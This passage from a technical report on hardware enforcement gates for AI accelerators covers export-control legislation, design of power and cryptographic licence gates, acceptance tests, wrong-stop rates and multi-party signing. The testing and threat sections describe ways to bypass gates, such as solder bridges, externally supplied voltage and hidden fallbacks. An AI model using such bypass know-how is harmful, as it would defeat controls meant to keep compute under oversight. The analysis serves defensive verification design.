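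Moving something larger would make a copy harder to hide. Williams and colleagues favour an active interposer, which takes over the voltage regulators and the network between chiplets. In the simulated 64-core processor, moving them reduced total silicon area by 18.5%, and the version with security features used 3.2% less power than an unprotected one on a passive interposer. Those savings may not carry over to an accelerator, whose network handles far more data.

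AMD's MI455X already divides its work in a similar way, since its compute dies reach memory through the larger dies beneath them. But those lower dies are full of fast, proprietary circuits, so inspecting them would be nearly as hard as inspecting the compute dies. A function small enough to audit easily is also easy to copy, so this approach works best when the parties trust the maker.

### What designers and legislators accept

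Nvidia has publicly refused to build a gate. In May 2025 a bipartisan group of US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to include technology to track smuggled chips. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the bill left room for later measures such as remote kill switches. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

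Reber calls a kill switch a permanent flaw outside the user's control and a gift to hackers. He notes that hospitals use Nvidia's GPUs in scanners and that air-traffic radar relies on them. As a precedent, he cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers found flaws in it that attackers could exploit. Nvidia also had foreign buyers to reassure. China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*.

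Supporters of hardware controls argue that they would let companies sell more chips abroad. An essay from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says that chips able to prove how their owners use them could go to countries now excluded for security reasons. It predicts that no company will develop the technology alone, and proposes a three-year public programme with an open design, costing about $30 million. Baker and colleagues share some of the concern about abuse, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

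Reber's arguments against secret backdoors have little force against a gate with a published design and a licence that visibly expires. His warning about single points of failure is much stronger, since losing the authoriser's key, for instance, would stop every chip that depended on it. A rule could exempt the GPUs in scanners and game consoles, but data centres also run hospital software. Ansari considers the main obstacle political, because many states would reject a switch that gave another country power over their computers.

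Congress has advanced legislation to track chips, but not to stop them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says the committee's version would also have the Commerce Department study further safeguards. That month, an industry association that includes Nvidia called the tracking requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

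By 11 November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, though the administration had not endorsed them (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent the three bills needed agreed to keep them in the final package. Congress still had to pass that package, which it has done every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, but it would not let anyone turn off a smuggled chip. Foster says he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. Of the measures now under discussion, that bill comes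 closest to requiring a gate.

Export conditions are tightening as well. One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. On 17 November the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments to Southeast Asian countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. On 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States specialising in GPU rental must install its Fleet Intelligence software, so that American officials can check where the chips are. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia has announced no penalties for refusing it.

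Fleet Intelligence reads data from the GPUs through a program on the server. On Blackwell and Rubin it can also check cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It cannot disable a GPU, which Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, describes as a deliberate choice to avoid fears of a kill switch. Nvidia has gone from offering customers tracking software to requiring some of them to use it, but it has not publicly indicated that it would accept a gate. Anyone planning a gate today should assume that Nvidia will not change its compute die unless a law or a large market gives it a reason.

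### Choosing a pair of gates

A sound choice takes five steps:

1. Decide who the adversary is. It may be a smuggler, a state that holds the chips, or a state whose own companies designed them.
2. Establish what cooperation is available, from the memory, regulator and package makers as well as from the compute die's designer.
3. Choose one gate that relies on physical dependence, and for which this adversary could not cheaply supply a replacement.
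4. Add a gate that checks a cryptographic licence for itself.
5. List what would open each gate, and change one of them if the same item appears on both lists. Common items are a key, a chip, a wire, a supplier and a factory.

A second independent gate makes an attacker do more work and lose more packages. If bypassing either gate takes one engineer a week and ruins 30% of packages, bypassing both takes two weeks and only 49% of packages survive. A state that wanted 10,000 unlocked accelerators would then need to start with about 20,400. If the same forged message opened both gates, the second would add no protection. A second gate can also stop the compute die by mistake, which is a reason not to add a third without a clear need.

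#### A chip designed jointly for a treaty

Suppose two rival states agree to design an accelerator together and to use no other kind for large training runs. The adversary is either state, helped by its chip companies. Engineers from both states can read the design and change the compute die.

The physical gate should control the main power supply. The security die would control regulators inside the package that feed every large rail. The cryptographic gate could be Petrie's security blocks, because joint design makes them much easier to audit. Each side could check that every path through the compute die includes several blocks.

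A compromised licence key is the most likely way for the security die and the blocks to fail together, so each should use a different key, held by a different group of officials. The factory could also defeat both by secretly altering the compute die to add a route around the blocks and a connection to a spare power rail. The states could have the voltage regulators made elsewhere and image random samples of both parts, although nobody can yet reliably match such images to a design. An owner who opened the package would still have to supply more than a thousand amperes and edit thousands of blocks.

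Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and four more years to deploy them widely. By that estimate, if work on this chip began in January 2027, it would be widely deployed between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

#### An existing design in a new package

Suppose the American government wants to license exports of Rubin, and Nvidia agrees to revise the package and firmware but not the compute dies. The adversary is a foreign owner who will open packages. The government trusts Nvidia, so it is not worried about hidden circuits.

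Rubin doesn't appear to have regulators in its package, which rules out the strongest power gates. The physical gate could instead be a small security die that supplies the higher-voltage rail the HBM stacks need to open rows of memory cells. The cryptographic gate would be firmware that checks licences. Each gate would make up for a weakness in the other. An owner who lost the HBM could still run some work from the cache and the server's memory, but the firmware would block that work too. An owner who found a flaw in the firmware would still have no HBM without opening each package and wiring in another supply.

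The firmware should check its own licence with its own key. If it relied on the security die's check instead, one flaw in the security die would open both gates. Nvidia's signing key remains a weak point, but whoever stole it could remove only the firmware gate.

A later package could move the memory gate into an active interposer. However, the monitors that Nabeel and colleagues simulated are far too slow for HBM, so the rail is the more realistic place to start.

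No published estimate covers such a revised package. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggested in 2024 that engineers could design and test one type of guarantee processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. A new package would probably take at least as long, because Nvidia would have to requalify it for heat, signal quality and reliability. China would have little reason to accept the new package as a treaty gate, since Nvidia would write the firmware and decide what the compute dies do without their HBM.

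## Testing a gate and limiting wrong stops

A gate should stop the compute die whenever permission lapses, and almost never at any other time. A laboratory can check the first requirement on a few dozen sample packages, but checking the second takes millions of hours of operation, because even very rare wrong stops add up across a large training run. Nobody appears to have published an acceptance test for such a gate, so the procedure here is an inference from how chips work.

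### An acceptance procedure

The testers first agree on a public workload in which each result depends on the one before, so that the latest result shows how much work the die has done. They also agree on how much activity a closed gate may leave. The limit is not always zero, since a package that loses only its HBM can still work from its cache and the server's memory. Four tests follow:

1. Close each gate alone, with the others open, and look for remaining activity.
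2. Remove the licence, the link to the server and the security die's own supply, one at a time, and confirm that the compute die stops each time.
3. Repeat both tests hot and cold, at high and low supply voltage, and on aged packages.
4. Reopen the gates and confirm that the package resumes its work without lost data or damage.

| Test | Sign of a hidden fallback | Sign of a merely obedient gate |
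|---|---|---|
| Closing each gate alone | The die goes quiet, then draws current again, perhaps from another rail | The die stops with its normal firmware but not with firmware written to ignore the gate |
| Removing the licence, link or supply | The die keeps working after the security die has lost power | The die stops when it receives an order, but runs on if the wire carrying the order breaks |
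| Temperature, voltage and ageing | The die stops in a warm laboratory but not in a cold one | The stop fails at low voltage, where the logic that reads the signal makes errors |
| Restarting | The work has moved on while the gate was closed | On-chip memory still holds data that a real power cut would have erased |

Electric current is the best evidence in the first test, because a die cannot calculate without drawing it and testers can measure it from outside. A closed power gate should bring the main rail's current to zero without raising the current on any other rail. A closed clock gate is harder to judge because the die still leaks current. If the leakage is 150 watts and drifts with temperature, testers could easily miss secret work at 1% of full speed, which would add less than 10 watts. They could alternate heavy and light tasks and average the difference in power over thousands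 of switches, which would be zero for a stopped die.

Current measurements do not show why the die stopped. To find out, testers need firmware written by engineers trying to defeat the gate, and the die's maker has to sign that firmware for the sample packages. With the gate closed, testers should also supply the missing voltage or clock from laboratory equipment. If the die starts again, they learn what little an attacker would need to supply to bypass the gate.

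In the second test, the testers should offer the security die an old licence, a licence for another chip's nonce and one with too few signatures. They should also deliberately damage the wiring. Texas Instruments' *TPSM656x0 Functional Safety FIT Rate, FMD and Pin FMA* (2025) lists what happens to a small regulator when each pin is disconnected or shorted. If the enable pin is disconnected or shorted to ground, the output turns off. If it is shorted to the supply, the regulator works normally. If a gate relied on this pin, cutting the wire would therefore turn the power off, but a single solder bridge from the pin to the supply would keep it on.

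Accidents of this kind are rare. Texas Instruments' *CSD967201-Q1 Functional Safety FIT Rate, FMD and Pin FMA* (2025) attributes 3% of die failures in a power stage (the switches and drivers of a larger regulator) to the enable function. At the estimated failure rate, that is about one such failure a year per million parts.

The third test consists mostly of repeating five trials, two that each close a gate and three that each remove one thing. Testers run them at every combination of three temperatures and three voltages, for a total of 45 trials per package. They then run the packages at high temperature and voltage for perhaps 1,000 hours, a common way to imitate years of use, and repeat all 45 trials.

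*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta finds servers that miscalculate without reporting an error. Meta runs the same training job several times, with the same data and only operations that always give the same output, and compares the saved results. The restart test could use a similar comparison. Testers could stop one package a thousand times, sometimes without warning, and compare its results with those of a package that never stopped. Slight damage would matter, because silent errors are slow to trace. In a job on about 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors from only seven servers caused 37 interruptions, and some investigations took several days.

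### What rival inspectors could share

Inspectors from both states could attend the same tests, each with their own meters, and keep the current readings, the licence messages and a hash of the firmware. Because the workload is public, these records would not contain anyone's models. The compute die's designer might object to sharing detailed current readings, which can reveal how a chip works, and release only totals. The security die's design is public, so the inspectors could share everything about it.

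The samples should be ordinary production packages, chosen at random after the factory finishes the batch so that it cannot prepare special ones. These packages would accept only real licences. The authoriser could safely sign real licences for the tests because each works for only one nonce.

Random sampling works well for finding large-scale cheating, provided the tests can detect a bad package. If 10,000 packages in a production run of a million have a faulty gate, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1,000 are faulty, the inspectors need about 3,000 samples for the same chance.

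A fallback might activate only after receiving a secret 64-bit number, and testers trying a billion numbers a second would need up to 585 years to try them all. If the maker had built the fallback into every die, every sample would pass, however many inspectors tested, and inspectors cannot yet reliably check scans of opened chips either. Sampling also cannot show what happens to a package after it leaves the factory.

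### How rare wrong stops must be

A large training job can stop often even without a gate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of Meta's run on 16,000 GPUs, of which 47 were planned and 419 unexpected. GPU problems caused nearly 60% of the unexpected ones. The job still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, and only three interruptions needed significant manual work.

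If each accelerator also had a gate that wrongly stopped it once every ten years, the 54-day run would have 16,000 × 54 ÷ 3,650, or about 237, wrong stops. That is half of Meta's total and nearly as many as GPU problems caused. If each recovery took ten minutes, the stops would take up about 40 hours, or 3% of the run.

The lost training time grows quickly with job size. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes and takes up to 10 minutes to recover, which leaves 44% of the time for training. The same gates would add 27 stops a day to the existing 80, so the job would fail every 13.4 minutes and useful time would drop to about 25%. Meta's newer method restarts only the group of GPUs that contains the failed one and cuts the stall to three minutes. With that method, the gates would reduce useful time by only about six percentage points.

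Engineers express such rates in FIT, the number of failures per billion hours of operation. Meta's run used 20.7 million GPU-hours, so its 466 interruptions come to about 22,500 FIT per GPU. If the gates may add 1% to that rate, each gate is limited to 225 FIT, or about one wrong stop every 500 years. Allowing 1% more failures in the 100,000-GPU job gives a similar limit, about 330 FIT. The 1% is a judgement, but an owner would be unlikely to notice an increase that small.

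Published estimates for power parts are well below this limit. Texas Instruments gives 22 to 23 FIT for the power stage and 31 for the small regulator, which includes its own coil. Texas Instruments' *Functional Safety Failure In Time (FIT) Rates* (2022) gives 30 for a similar regulator. The table assumes every failure stops the accelerator.

| Source of stops | FIT per accelerator | Years between stops | Stops in a 54-day run on 16,000 |
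|---|---|---|---|
| All interruptions in Meta's run | 22,500 | 5 | 466 |
| A gate that errs once in ten years | 11,400 | 10 | 237 |
| 40 power stages, enough for 1,250 amperes | 880 | 130 | 18 |
| A gate that adds 1% to Meta's interruptions | 225 | 510 | 4.7 |
| One small regulator | 31 | 3,700 | 0.6 |

A security die that supplies one small rail could therefore comfortably meet the limit. One that contains the main regulators probably could not, although it would replace board regulators, which also fail.

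These figures come from reliability handbooks rather than parts in use, and they assume conditions in cars and motor controls. According to slides published by PSMA, a power-electronics trade association, the FIT method assumes a constant failure rate, but new parts often fail at a higher rate. Mitsubishi Electric's *Power Module Reliability* (2019) gives a range of several to several hundred FIT for its kind of module once in use. At 300 FIT, a gate would slightly exceed the 1% limit. HBM faults caused 23% of interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, more than any other single cause, so a gate on the HBM supply would add a part to the least reliable component.

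False alarms and missing licences may cause more wrong stops than hardware faults do. Tamper sensors and voltage detectors can raise false alarms, but there appears to be no published rate for these in an accelerator package. Licences can also fail to arrive. If 16,000 accelerators each needed one licence a day, a 54-day run would use 864,000, and staying within the 1% limit would mean losing no more than one in 185,000. Hourly renewal with a 24-hour ceiling makes that limit easy to meet when faults are brief, since about 24 attempts in a row would have to fail. A lasting fault in the licence server would still stop thousands of accelerators at once.

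An owner could also reduce the damage by keeping spare accelerators ready, as Meta does, but the spares would need valid licences while they sat idle.

A pilot could measure the rate of false alarms before anyone relied on the gates. The security dies would run normally and record each decision to close, but leave the compute dies running. If 16,000 security dies recorded no wrong decision in 35 days, the false-alarm rate would be below 225 FIT with 95% confidence. The pilot would not count faults in the switches, because the gates would never close.

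### The gate as a weapon

Whoever controls the licences can also use them to attack. If one state's accelerators needed a rival's signature and had 24-hour allowances, the rival could stop most of that state's AI computing within a day by refusing to sign. Stopping the chips together would also strain the electricity grid, since *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that a large training job starting or stopping can already change a data centre's demand by tens of megawatts.

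A state could gain even more by first bypassing the restrictions on its own chips and then refusing to sign for everyone else's, a scenario Aarne and Petrie describe. In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and winning an unrestricted AI race is worth *W*. If the race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*, and the first state to break the agreement otherwise wins with probability *p*, then breaking it is worthwhile when *W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* is greater than 1. With *W* at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, *p* has to exceed 74%. The power to shut down a rival's chips would raise *p*, so a badly designed gate could make the agreement less stable.

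An attacker could use a backdoor in the security die to do damage that looks like ordinary unreliability. Stopping 27 accelerators a day out of 100,000 would be enough to cut a job's useful time from 44% to 25%. Owners could compare the number of stops with the rate measured in the pilot, and send stopped packages to a laboratory that both sides trust. These checks would catch a large rise in stops but not a small one.

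#### Sharing the signing power

Requiring several signatures on each licence stops one party from issuing it alone, but each additional required signature makes the licence easier to block. If *k* of *n* parties must sign, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals block the licence. With five parties, if all five must sign, any one of them can stop everyone's chips. If one signature is enough, blocking a licence takes refusals from all five, so any one of them can keep its own chips running whatever the others decide.

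Aarne and Petrie suggest the one-signature rule for operating licences to protect against abuse. The rule would still work against smugglers, but it would not allow enforcement against the signing states. Requiring signatures from two of three blocs prevents any bloc from acting alone, though two could combine against the third.

Aarne and Petrie also consider requiring all parties to sign any change to the chips' firmware or rules, while letting a smaller number extend the current version so that a failed negotiation would not shut everything down. A state could then cheat by agreeing to stricter rules in public and secretly signing an extension of the old ones for its own data centres. As a partial remedy, they propose keeping each signing key inside a device that numbers its signatures and will not produce two that conflict. They add that some states may want a veto, because a state that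 had fallen behind in AI could use it to demand a slower pace or a share of the technology.

The same choice arises when rival blocs each build a processor for the security die. If both processors must agree before the gate opens, neither bloc can secretly let its own chips run. But either bloc can stop the other's chips, and because a fault in either processor causes a wrong stop, random faults cause about twice as many wrong stops as they would with a single processor.

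#### Time, slowdown and damage

Slowing the chip before stopping it has the same tradeoff as a longer allowance, because it gives both lawful owners and violators more time. If an expired licence halved the clock speed for two weeks before the gate closed, a lawful owner could repair a broken licence server without losing the whole job, but a violator would get the equivalent of another week at full speed.

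The gate should also be unable to damage the compute die, which rules out control over the die's voltage and any circuit that destroys it after tampering. This design gives up the permanent tamper response that Petrie and Aarne consider necessary against a state in open breach. A milder response would lock the security die until the authorisers signed a recovery message. The owner would then lose a few days to a false alarm instead of losing the package, but an attacker would keep an intact compute die to practise on.
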